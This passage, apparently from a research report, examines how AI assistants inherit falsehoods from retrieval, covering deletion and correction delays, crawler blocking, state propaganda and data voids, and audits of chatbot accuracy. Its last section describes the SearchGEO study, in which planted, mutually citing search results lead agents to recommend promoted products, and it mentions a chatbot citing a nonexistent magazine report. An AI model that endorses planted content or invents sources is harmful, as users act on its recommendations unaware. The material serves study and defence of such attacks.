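Mukkuzhi and colleagues turn this idea into a standard, "semantic erasure." A database meets it if, after a record is deleted, the results for relevant queries are statistically indistinguishable from those it would have given if nobody had ever inserted the record. This standard has the same form as the test for an inherited moderation failure, and it is much stricter than checking whether the deleted text still turns up.

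Deletion met the looser standard in all 270 trials, which covered five database systems. The deleted record never reappeared among the top 40 results.

To test the stricter standard, they created 500 fictional health records and chose 18 of them as targets. Using three random starting points gave 54 comparisons. For each target, they wrote a query that returned it first, recorded the top five results, deleted the target and ran the query again. They measured how far the average position of the top five moved. The median shift was 0.152, compared with 0.041 when they deleted a similar record from outside the top five. Deleting the target caused the larger shift in 53 of the 54 comparisons and also changed more of the words in the results.

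This is doubtful evidence of leftover influence. If the first of five results disappears, a sixth document moves up, and the average position has to change. The researchers' own small example starts with three results, at positions (0.9, 0.2), (0.7, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.1). After they delete the first, a document at (0.5, 0.6) takes its place, and the average moves by about 0.19. But a search would have returned the same three documents if the deleted one had never been in the index, so the deletion fully meets the definition of semantic erasure.

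The comparison with a similar record doesn't help, because deleting a record from outside the top five leaves no gap in the top five to fill. The most telling result is that the shift stayed at 0.152 when Mukkuzhi and colleagues rebuilt the index from scratch without the deleted record. They conclude that a rebuild can't restore the index that would have existed without the record, but the rebuilt index never contained it, so it provides the comparison the definition requires. If an ordinary deletion and a full rebuild give the same figure, that figure most likely reflects the record's absence.

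They also report that the problem grew when they added 2,500 new records close to a deleted one, because the original results then vanished from the top. Adding that many nearby records would probably crowd out the old results in any index.

Deleted entries may nonetheless affect search results. Searches on the cloud systems took about 16 milliseconds longer after a deletion, which is consistent with searches passing through the remains of deleted entries. A fair test would compare results from two indexes of the same 499 records, where one index had previously held a 500th record that was then deleted.

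For someone trying to get a false post out of an assistant's answers, the 270 successful deletions matter more than the shift, because they suggest that a vector index stops returning text once the deletion reaches it. Most of the delay probably comes before that point.

### The right to be forgotten

Europeans have been able to legally force such an update since 2014, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Google in a case about old search results. The ruling established the "right to be forgotten", which lets a person ask a search engine to stop listing pages about them that are inadequate, irrelevant, excessive or inaccurate. The EU later wrote a right to erasure into Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law. For a search engine, this means delisting a page rather than taking it down (Vilella and Ruffo, *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten*,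 2025).

Removing a page from a conventional search engine is fairly easy technically. The engine's index, like the one at the back of a book, lists the pages for each word, and engineers can take a page off those lists. Deciding whether to remove it is the slow part. Staufer (2025) reports in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that companies typically have a month to comply with a request, which they can extend by two more. Google receives an average of 47,000 requests a month to delist a web address, 84 percent of them from private individuals.

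Many of these requests fail. Nearly half of the requests concern categories such as professional life, politics, wrongdoing or things the person wrote, where Google approves 3 to 34 percent, depending on the category. It approves 48 to 97 percent in more sensitive categories, such as home addresses, ethnicity or sexual orientation. A low approval rate can be justified, because the right has to be balanced against the public's interest in knowing, for example, that a financial adviser has a fraud conviction.

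An assistant can still use a page that has been delisted under the right to be forgotten. Delisting removes the page from search results for the person's name, but a search for the event it describes may still find it. An assistant writes its own queries, so if a user asks about a person, it might search for their former employer, retrieve the delisted page and include the name in its answer. To honour the delisting, the assistant's provider would have to check the finished answer, or at least the retrieved pages, as well as the query.

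A page that stays available for a month while the company considers the request would also add 900 exposed answers, at the exposure model's invented rate of 30 a day.

Even prompt delisting does not remove what a model learned in training. Staufer tested 15 models on facts about 200 people. The models tended to have memorized more about people with a larger presence on the web, and larger models memorized more. "Unlearning" methods adjust a trained model to suppress particular facts. They avoid the expense of retraining the model without the data, but they don't guarantee that the facts are gone, and people have often managed to extract the supposedly forgotten information.

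Regulators disagree on whether the law requires any of this. Data protection authorities in Hamburg and Denmark have argued that a model's parameters contain statistical relationships between pieces of words and therefore no personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, holds that a model trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous. In the meantime, an assistant could leave a delisted page out of its search results but still repeat the same fact from its training.

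The right to be forgotten is also of limited use against the heater post, because it covers information about people and the post makes a false claim about a heater.

### Deletion terms in data licences

A platform that licenses its content to an AI company can require by contract that the company delete any kind of post the platform removes. The platform can also notify the company of each removal, so the company doesn't have to wait for a crawler to detect it.

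Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, accusing it of taking Reddit content without a licence and not removing deleted posts from its systems. The complaint alleged that licensed companies connect to a service called the Compliance API, which notifies them when users delete posts, and that Anthropic had no such connection. Anthropic disputes Reddit's claims.

Reddit sells licences, so it has an obvious interest in arguing that only paying customers can respect its users' wishes. Its technical point is still sound, because a company that copied a page last month won't know whether the page has since been changed or removed unless it is notified or checks again.

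The value of a deletion clause depends on details that the public mostly can't see. A clause about posts that users delete might not cover posts that moderators remove, which matter most for harmful content. It might also apply to the stored data but not to summaries or to a model already trained on it. If moderators removed the heater post because it was dangerous, but the licensee receives only the post's identification number and not the reason, the assistant has no more cause than before to doubt the same claim on another forum. A licence also binds only the companies that sign it, which is one reason for proposals to share removal notices more widely.

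### When a correction never arrives

An assistant can also keep repeating a false statement because the platform hasn't corrected it. The exposure model applies here too, with days until correction in place of days until removal.

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, is an extreme example. A language model writes its articles and is supposed to approve or reject changes that readers suggest. In the first months, it typically decided in about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson reported in August 2026 that it had stopped reviewing suggestions around April 24 (*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*).

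DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks, and wondered whether the model was avoiding sensitive topics. To test this, they suggested an uncontroversial correction, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Other readers had already submitted the same correction, some of them the day after the sale, and all of the suggestions were still waiting. DiResta and Robertson then collected 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decision from the previous three months. To check that the articles weren't changing in some less visible way, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24, and found that the text of every page was the same.

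Readers and the system had labelled 97 percent of all submissions as factual updates, and the model had accepted 76.5 percent of these before April, so bad suggestions don't explain the halt. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting for a decision.

DiResta and Robertson published 53 days after readers first pointed out the missing SpaceX correction. At the hypothetical rate of 30 exposed answers a day, its absence would have led to about 1,600 such answers in that time, far more than four days of persistence would.

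How much of this reached other assistants is uncertain. In March 2026 the marketing-data company Ahrefs counted roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, against about 25 million for Wikipedia. That count came out before the freeze, so it doesn't show whether assistants kept using the site afterward, though they would have had little reason to stop. Klonick and DiResta point out that a site can still look authoritative after it falls out of date, and that someone using an assistant may not know the answer draws on Grokipedia.

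A frozen page is in one way harder for an assistant to handle than a deleted one. When a crawler returns to a deleted page, it gets an error, and the index can drop the text. A crawler that returned to Grokipedia in July got a normal page with the same wrong text, so more frequent visits would not have helped. The best clue was the date of the last change, but that is ambiguous on its own because an accurate article about a medieval battle can also go unchanged for months.

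The site's public record of edits was also unreliable. Grokipedia appears to have rewritten its articles on a large scale on March 14. Each suggested edit was tied to a particular passage, and if that passage no longer existed, the system changed the edit's status from "accepted" to "rejected". On the entry for the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten accepted edits now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include their content. An assistant that used this record to judge the article would wrongly conclude that Grokipedia had turned those edits down.

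The freeze lasted about five months. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish news report of September 30, found Grok checking pages and processing suggestions again, and IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) reported a redesigned version the next day. In *Slopopedia lurches back*, the blogger Camestros Felapton (2026) noted that the entry on the British politician Andy Burnham finally reflected his move from mayor of Greater Manchester to prime minister, but still found many errors on less notable pages. Those pages may wait longest for a correction even with the system running, because they depend on very few people. Thirteen contributors had made 42.6 percent of all human suggestions.

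## Which sources assistants can reach and what they cite

A false forum post or a correction can affect an assistant's answer only if the search system reaches it. Website owners, licensing departments and search companies decide which pages a model can find before it starts comparing sources. Moderators have almost no say in those decisions, which can affect the answer more than anything moderators do to a post.

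### Sites that turn AI crawlers away

Reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) checked 3,369 reputable sites and 710 misinformation sites for robots.txt rules against 63 AI crawlers. They took the sites from the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, which reviews news sources by hand. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. Ten of the 14 most popular misinformation sites they could check set no limits on AI crawlers.

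Most of this gap opened within two years. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its training crawler, GPTBot, 23 percent of the reputable sites blocked an AI crawler. That share reached 50 percent by January 2024 and nearly 60 percent by May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites blocking one rose from 4.6 to 9.2 percent. Publishers seem to follow news about crawlers closely. In July 2024, a month after reports that the AI search company Perplexity had ignored robots.txt, 26 reputable sites that had given its crawler partial access withdrew it. According to VOA, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, also found in 2024 that two-thirds of high-quality news sites blocked AI models.

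These figures don't show that assistants mostly see the worse part of the web. The 60 percent figure counts sites that block at least one of 63 crawlers, and reputable sites most often block GPTBot. A newspaper that blocks only GPTBot, a training crawler, can still appear in ChatGPT's search results. About 45 percent of the reputable sites also blocked ChatGPT-User, which opens pages at a user's request and may not follow robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not check whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt, and they couldn't see which sites any company had trained on.

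The researchers also requested each site's home page under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, to find sites that block a crawler outright instead of asking it to stay away in robots.txt. The gap between reputable and misinformation sites nearly disappeared for ClaudeBot, which was blocked by 24.8 percent of reputable sites and 25.6 percent of misinformation sites. For Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0 and 10.2 percent. Of the 56 misinformation sites that blocked both crawlers, only one had a matching rule in its robots.txt. Misinformation sites are therefore probably less open to AI than their robots.txt files suggest.

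A paywall can keep an assistant from reading a full article even when robots.txt allows its crawler, because the crawler may get only the opening paragraphs shown to non-subscribers. Assistants often get the reporting anyway from another site's page. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that several AI search tools seemed to bypass robots.txt, and that the tools cited syndicated and copied versions of articles. If the newspaper later corrects its article, the copies may keep the mistake.

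### Answering questions about BBC stories without the BBC

The BBC bars many AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against companies, including Perplexity, that take its articles without permission. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how well six chatbots with web search could answer questions about BBC news under these restrictions. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they gave the chatbots multiple-choice questions based on that day's BBC stories in six languages, for a total of 2,100 questions.

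Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never. Yet GPT-5 got 85 percent of the questions right and Claude 90 percent, because other outlets carried the same facts. These scores are somewhat inflated by the answer options given with each question. On a day when the researchers also asked the questions without them, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that Grok cited the BBC more because xAI is less careful about publishers' restrictions. They cite a security company's finding that one request for Grok to open a page produced 16 visits from 12 internet addresses, none of them identified as xAI's. If they are right, assistants from companies that respect publishers' restrictions have less access to the original reporting.

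Relying on second-hand sources can lead chatbots to wrong answers. Most of their errors came from the search: of 1,497 errors, 39 percent came from finding nothing useful and 33 percent from finding a page on the same subject with different details. For example, a BBC article in Hindi put Indians at 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots found English maritime reports that gave 10 to 12 percent. Accuracy in Hindi was 79 percent, at least 9 points below every other language, and the chatbots cited English Wikipedia for Hindi questions more than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have biased the results towards English.

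A licence could give assistants access to the original article again. Suzgun and colleagues cite an analysis by a British think tank, the Institute for Public Policy Research, which found the BBC absent from ChatGPT's answers about UK news and attributed this to licensing. But Columbia Journalism Review found that chatbots could still cite a publisher inaccurately even when the chatbot's owner had signed a deal with that publisher.

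Two people who ask two chatbots the same question may get answers drawn from largely different sources. Neither can tell whether a newspaper is missing because it published nothing on the subject, because it blocked the crawler, or because it and the chatbot's developer didn't agree on a price.

### Reddit's two falls in ChatGPT

Access can also change suddenly for reasons unrelated to the source. Klonick and DiResta report that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from roughly 10 percent to around 2 percent in September 2025, and that the drop lowered Reddit's share price by more than 10 percent. OpenAI gave no public explanation.

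Outside analysts pointed to a change at Google, which around September 11 had stopped supporting a search setting that let people and automated tools request 100 results at once. Companies that collect and sell Google results could then see only the top 10 or 20. If ChatGPT got some of its results through these companies, it would have lost access to a Reddit thread ranked 40th, even though nothing about the thread or the forum had changed. The marketing-data company Semrush doubted that this explained the whole fall and suggested that OpenAI had also deliberately rebalanced its sources.

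The second fall came in August 2026. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) cites data from Promptwatch, a company that tracks what chatbots cite. Reddit averaged 3.83 percent of ChatGPT Search citations from July 18 to August 7 but 0.52 percent from August 14 to 17, a drop of 86 percent. The decline began on August 8, the day ChatGPT changed how it breaks a question into search queries.

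That coincidence is the best clue so far, but Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* points out that timing alone doesn't establish a cause. Zimmer's *Reddit citations in ChatGPT collapse* notes that Promptwatch could not rule out a fault in its own data collection, and OpenAI had not confirmed any change. The programmer Willison (2026) looked for signs that OpenAI had instructed ChatGPT to avoid Reddit and found none.

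ChatGPT had not stopped using Reddit. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes a search aimed at one Reddit community, with a time window of 3,650 days, or about ten years. Six of the answer's eight citations went to that community. The fall therefore seems to depend on the question, and for some questions Reddit's moderators may have as much influence on the answer as before. The long window also brings in posts from before Reddit introduced its current form of quarantine in 2018.

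If the chance of retrieving the space-heater post fell by 86 percent, the hypothetical 30 exposed answers a day would drop to about four. That is a larger improvement than most moderators could achieve, though nobody intended it. But the replies warning that the post was wrong would become equally hard to find, and another source would take Reddit's place in the results, perhaps the official recall notice or an unmoderated forum.

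Klonick and DiResta call this kind of change "invisible source skew", the gradual shaping of an information environment by AI companies' routine decisions about which sources to retrieve, which to maintain and which datasets to buy. Their example of poor maintenance is Grokipedia, which went months without corrections. For datasets, they cite Google's $10 million bid in August 2026 for the internal records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including about 100 million emails. Healthy companies don't sell their employees' emails, so a model trained on such records may learn about business disproportionately from companies that failed.

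Each of these decisions may be sensible on its own, and Klonick and DiResta don't allege bad intent in any of them. They also accept that newspapers and libraries were never neutral gatekeepers, but a reader could at least see which newspaper had made the choice. "Skew" is harder to measure because it requires a baseline, and there is no obvious reason why 10 percent was the right share for Reddit and 2 percent the wrong one. The lack of notice is easier to object to, because outsiders needed weeks even to identify a possible cause of the first fall.

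### What search did to chatbots' accuracy

NewsGuard regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims in the news. In its anniversary audit, NewsGuard (2025) found that ten leading chatbots had done so 35 percent of the time, up from 18 percent a year earlier. TIME linked the rise to the chatbots' new ability to search the web before answering. Search gives a model access to rumours too recent to be in its training data, which it may find before anyone has published a correction.

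But search also has large benefits. When Suzgun and colleagues turned it off, accuracy on questions about North American news fell from 89–97 percent to 51–61 percent. Search can make a chatbot better informed overall while also making it more likely to repeat a new false claim.

The 35 percent figure is no longer current. A July 2026 NewsGuard audit, reported in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), found a rate of 24 percent in English, but it used different claims, so the two figures don't show a trend.

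### Questions about Taiwan

Lin and Blachez tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims from Chinese state media or pro-China social media users. Five claims were about Taiwan and five about Western countries. The analysts asked about each claim in English and in Mandarin, once neutrally and once as a user who already believed it. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33 percent of the Mandarin answers and 24 percent of the English ones. (A third type of prompt imitated a propagandist, and these rates leave it out.)

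The audit's title puts the emphasis on language, but the subject of the claim made at least as much difference:

| Subject of the false claim | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| Western countries | 15% | 25% |

Even in English, the chatbots repeated claims about Taiwan more than twice as often as claims about the West. Lin and Blachez think this is probably because few international outlets cover local Taiwanese news, so Chinese state media dominate the results. Google blamed the same problem, a data void, for the advice to eat rocks, but in this case someone has a political interest in filling the void.

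One of the claims was that eight million Taiwanese citizens had signed an online petition to impeach their president, Lai Ching-te. The French company Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence for it when asked in English, but when asked in Mandarin, it answered yes and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, one of 13 fake news sites that Viginum, the French government's agency against foreign interference, has traced to employees of Chinese state media.

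Censorship worsens the shortage of sources in Mandarin, because Chinese platforms remove much of what contradicts the official account. This resembles wrongful removal but doesn't quite fit the definition, because the censored material often breaks Chinese law.

The rates for individual chatbots are imprecise because each is based on only 20 counted answers per language. The widest gap is Meta AI's, at 10 percent in English (two answers) and 25 percent in Mandarin (five). ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. The audit also lists Gemini 2.0 and Grok-2 among the products tested, although Suzgun and colleagues had tested Gemini 3 and Grok 4 five months earlier. If the list is right, the audit's scores for Gemini and Grok are a poor guide to what most users were getting.

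### The Pravda network

Researchers' most open disagreement about data voids concerns a Russian operation. In February 2024, Viginum exposed a coordinated network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe in several languages. The network, now usually known as Pravda, published over 3.6 million articles that year, according to investigations summarized in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about an openly available language model.

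NewsGuard claims that the network publishes to influence what chatbots answer, rather than to persuade people directly (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). Other researchers have called this tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots. In NewsGuard's test, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of their answers.

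Alyukov and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They asked four chatbots about claims the network had spread. Five percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, mostly while warning about them. They concluded that such references reflect a shortage of credible pages more than successful manipulation. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, similarly found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*.

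Much of the gap between a third and 5 percent probably comes from the choice of questions. Still, the two explanations lead to different predictions. If volume alone explained why chatbots repeat Russian falsehoods, they would do so even about events with plenty of good reporting. In June 2026, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it, all six rejected the premise. The results on Taiwan are also evidence against the volume explanation, as is Liu and colleagues' experiment, in which planted details appeared in a far larger share of answers about the invented protocol than about the real debate.

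The evidence therefore favours data voids as the reason chatbots repeat the network's claims, though the network's operators may still be trying to make this happen. Anyone who publishes 10,000 articles a day in many languages will sometimes be the only source on a subject, and an operator who understood data voids would aim for them. An article in Lawfare argues that state-backed outlets often do this with AI models as the main target. The network's volume is well documented, but its purpose is only inferred from that volume.

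The operators' intentions hardly matter to someone who gets a bad answer, but the remedy depends on which explanation is right. The developers of TildeOpen removed the network's sites from their training data, along with other domains under EU sanctions. That is a reasonable precaution against a known source, but another unreliable source could still fill the void. Filling it with reliable pages would be a more lasting remedy. Wack and other researchers found that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers, though no organization can fact-check every local rumour in every language. An assistant could also tell the user that it had found nothing reliable.

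### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

Journalists call partisan websites that pose as independent local news "pink slime." Before the 2026 US midterm elections, NewsGuard analysts tested how chatbots treat these sites. They published the results in Politico Magazine on September 25, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the main figures. The analysts chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and asked seven chatbots questions about candidates and issues. The chatbots cited at least one of the sites in 48.2 percent of their 168 answers, and only one answer mentioned that a site was partisan.

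The count ranged from 17 of ChatGPT's 24 answers to 7 of Grok's. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of all answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent, probably because the left-leaning sites published much more often.

The analysts based their questions on what the 12 sites had recently covered, so the 48.2 percent measures how often chatbots cite such a site when it has written about the subject. The rate for election questions in general must be lower, though the two rates may be close for questions about a close race with little local reporting.

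NewsGuard also has a financial interest in the result, because alarming audits help advertise its browser extension. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that the extension costs $4.95 a month and has displayed NewsGuard's ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini since May 2026. This interest matters less for citation counts, which anyone can check by following the links, than for audits of false claims, where NewsGuard chooses the claims from its own proprietary database and its analysts write the prompts.

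A month later, NPR, which doesn't sell ratings, found much the same thing when it investigated a different network, whose operators it could not identify (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers about competitive House races, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

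Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting these sites. Both companies could access the sites on the open web, so the difference probably lies in how each company selects its sources. As with the hot-dog article, no platform's moderators were involved, so these cases are not inherited moderation failures. In each case, the search system was the first point at which anyone could have left the site out or noted what it was.

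### Bad sources and wrong answers

Counting a chatbot's bad citations can give the opposite impression from counting its wrong answers. The startup Forum AI counted both in a test it released in May 2026. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes the test, which put 3,136 questions about politics, health, the economy and other subjects to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. About 15 percent of the 12,542 answers cited at least one foreign state-controlled outlet. For foreign policy questions, the share was 35 percent overall, 51 percent for ChatGPT and 44 percent for Grok.

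Some of these citations were reasonable, since an answer about China's position may need a Chinese source. Others were hard to defend. When asked what form of government the United States has, Claude cited Global Times, a nationalist Chinese state tabloid.

The sites a chatbot cites are weak evidence of whether its answer is right. ChatGPT, which often cited state media on foreign policy, was the most accurate of the four chatbots overall, with at least one factual error in about 9 percent of its answers. Claude had the best average score for source quality but made an error in 41 percent of its answers. A chatbot can misread an excellent newspaper, or cite a propaganda outlet for something true, such as the date of a summit.

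Forum AI's most quoted figure is that 90 percent of answers about elections were flawed. An answer counted as flawed if it failed on accuracy, political neutrality or choice of sources. Nearly 36 percent contained a factual error, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). More than half of the election answers therefore failed only on neutrality or sources, and people disagree more about what counts as a failure on those criteria than on accuracy.

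Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI judges, which it had adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86 percent of the time. If the judges were wrong in the other 14 percent of cases on each of the three checks, independently, they would fail a flawless answer on at least one check about 36 percent of the time (1 − 0.86³). The real mistakes may be fewer or may tend to coincide, but the combined failure rate will be too high if the judges are even slightly too strict. Anthropic responded to the study by asking to see the underlying data.

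### Chatbots and search engines on the same questions

None of these audits shows whether people would have done better with an ordinary search. NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines in July 2026, using 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each narrative, one neutral and one that assumed it was true, and put all 30 to six chatbots and four search engines: Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex.

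A chatbot's answer counted as a debunking only if it corrected the claim at the start, analyzed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. To compare chatbots with search, NPR looked at answers that didn't challenge the falsehood at all. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically.

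By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The test was lenient to search engines, because a results page passed if it had one good link, whether or not a reader would have chosen it. It was also lenient to chatbots. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a nonexistent report in the magazine Le Point. It didn't challenge the claim until the sixth paragraph of its answer, and then it said only that it couldn't find official confirmation, which fell short of debunking it.

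The AI summaries that appear above search results debunked the falsehoods more often than not, but left them unchallenged more often than the links below the summaries did. Google's summaries debunked most of the falsehoods, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result is based on only a few answers.

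Google objected that many of the responses counted as failures gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask the questions tested. DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint. Both companies are right that the results are not an everyday error rate. But data voids occur mostly on unusual subjects, so a test of popular questions would miss much of the problem.

It is also fair to test leading questions, since people who have heard a rumour often ask why something happened instead of whether it did. When Suzgun and colleagues slipped a false detail into questions about real news, accuracy fell from 88–96 percent to 70 percent for Grok 4 and 19 percent for GPT-5. Half of the questions in the NPR test assumed a falsehood, so three-quarters is a respectable score. But professional fact-checkers had already investigated all 15 narratives, and a rumour that nobody has looked into would probably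 be harder.

The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely the same rate as those sites appeared among the search links. The chatbots' advantage therefore seems to come from more often flagging such material as doubtful, rather than from access to more reliable sources. ChatGPT, for example, noted that the figures for the Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Assistants do filter some of what they inherit, so someone who asks a chatbot about a foreign rumour may be safer than someone who skims a page of links.

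The filter isn't reliable. State-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a narrative than in those where it succeeded, so those sources may still have influenced it. The filter also works better in some products than in others, as the search summaries show. The companies don't explain the difference, but a summary that has to appear almost immediately may leave less time for checking. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, finds that chatbots usually give a better answer when he asks them to recheck the evidence.

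Google has updated several of its responses to the tested questions, and Bing no longer shows a summary for the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft. Anyone repeating the test will therefore need new falsehoods to find out whether the products have improved more generally.

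## When an agent recommends or acts on what it retrieved

Someone who reads an AI answer saying the space heater is safe can still look up the recall before plugging it in. If they instead ask an agent to buy a cheap heater, it might find the recalled model second-hand, read the forum post claiming that the recall was called off, and place the order. The buyer gets a confirmation and a delivery date. They never asked about a recall, so they have no reason to open a forum thread about one.

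An agent can recommend a product because of a page it retrieved, or act on the page by opening a link, paying for something or installing a program. The more it does for the user, the less the user sees of the source and the harder the result is to undo. If the agent installs a program that sends the user's password to a thief, for example, the user can't take the password back.

People may not check the source of an assistant's suggestion even when they act on it themselves. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable page on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The code exposed his private key, a secret that works like a password, and he lost about $2,500. He could have checked the page, but he had received the code as ChatGPT's suggestion rather than a stranger's.

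Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) study this kind of endorsement in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* They count an agent's claims, recommendations and actions as endorsement when these are based on manipulated web content. An agent that resists commands hidden in a page can still endorse a claim because it relies on the page's false evidence.

### Planted search results

Chen and colleagues built SearchGEO to test whether agents endorse what planted web pages promote. They wrote 44 requests for advice, split evenly among health, finance, law and consumer technology, and chose a product or service for the planted pages to promote in each case. The agents received stored Google results, with planted pages replacing the first result or the first three. Each of 13 models handled every request once with clean results and six times with different kinds of planted material, for 308 cases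 per model. Another language model judged whether each answer recommended the promoted product or service.

On average, the models recommended it in 13.4 percent of the cases with planted material. The table gives each model's overall rate and its rates for the three most effective kinds of material.

| Model | All planted material | One source that looks authoritative | Three sources that agree | Three sources that cite one another |
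|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
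| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

Each figure in the last three columns is based on 44 answers, so one answer is 2.3 percent. The other kinds of material used text hidden from human readers, or search summaries that did not match their pages. None of these worked more than 2.4 percent of the time on average.

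All of these rates apply only when the planted pages rank high in the search results, where the researchers put them. In the exposure model, they are the chance of endorsement when retrieval is certain. If the planted pages reached the agent in only one search out of 100, Gemini 3 Flash would recommend the product about 0.3 percent of the time. For the three-source rates to apply, someone would have to get three pages to the top of the results, which is hard for a question about mortgages but may be easy in a data void, as the hot-dog article showed.

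The cheaper model did worse in the pairs from Anthropic (Haiku and Sonnet), OpenAI (nano and mini) and DeepSeek (Flash and Pro). Chen and colleagues warn that users who choose a cheaper model can get a less safe one without knowing it.

The two safest models seem to have resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet often pointed out that some results looked coordinated and based its answer on the others. GPT-5.4 mini searched only 1.36 times per case on average and probably relied on what it had learned in training.

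To find out what made the planted material persuasive, the researchers varied the number of sources Gemini 3 Flash received. It recommended the product 39 percent of the time with one source, 55 percent with two distinct sources that agreed, and 77 percent with three. Neither repeating one source up to three times nor moving the planted results up or down the list made much difference. The model apparently treated distinct sources as independent evidence, though their agreement proves little if they copied one another.

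In the earlier puzzle of three forums that host the same false claim, removing one copy may make a difference after all. On these figures, going from three apparently independent sources to two would cut endorsement from 77 to 55 percent. One forum's moderators could therefore prevent some bad recommendations even if the other forums did nothing. Chen and colleagues varied the number of sources only for the model that was easiest to mislead, so whether this holds for other models is unknown.

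Counting recommendations also misses some of the influence. When three planted sources cited one another, 15 percent of the answers that did not recommend the product still moved substantially towards it, compared with the same model's answers to clean results. Asking a model to check itself may not help much. On consumer technology, models rated the credibility of their own misled answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while an outside model that did not know about the planting rated them at 0.30.

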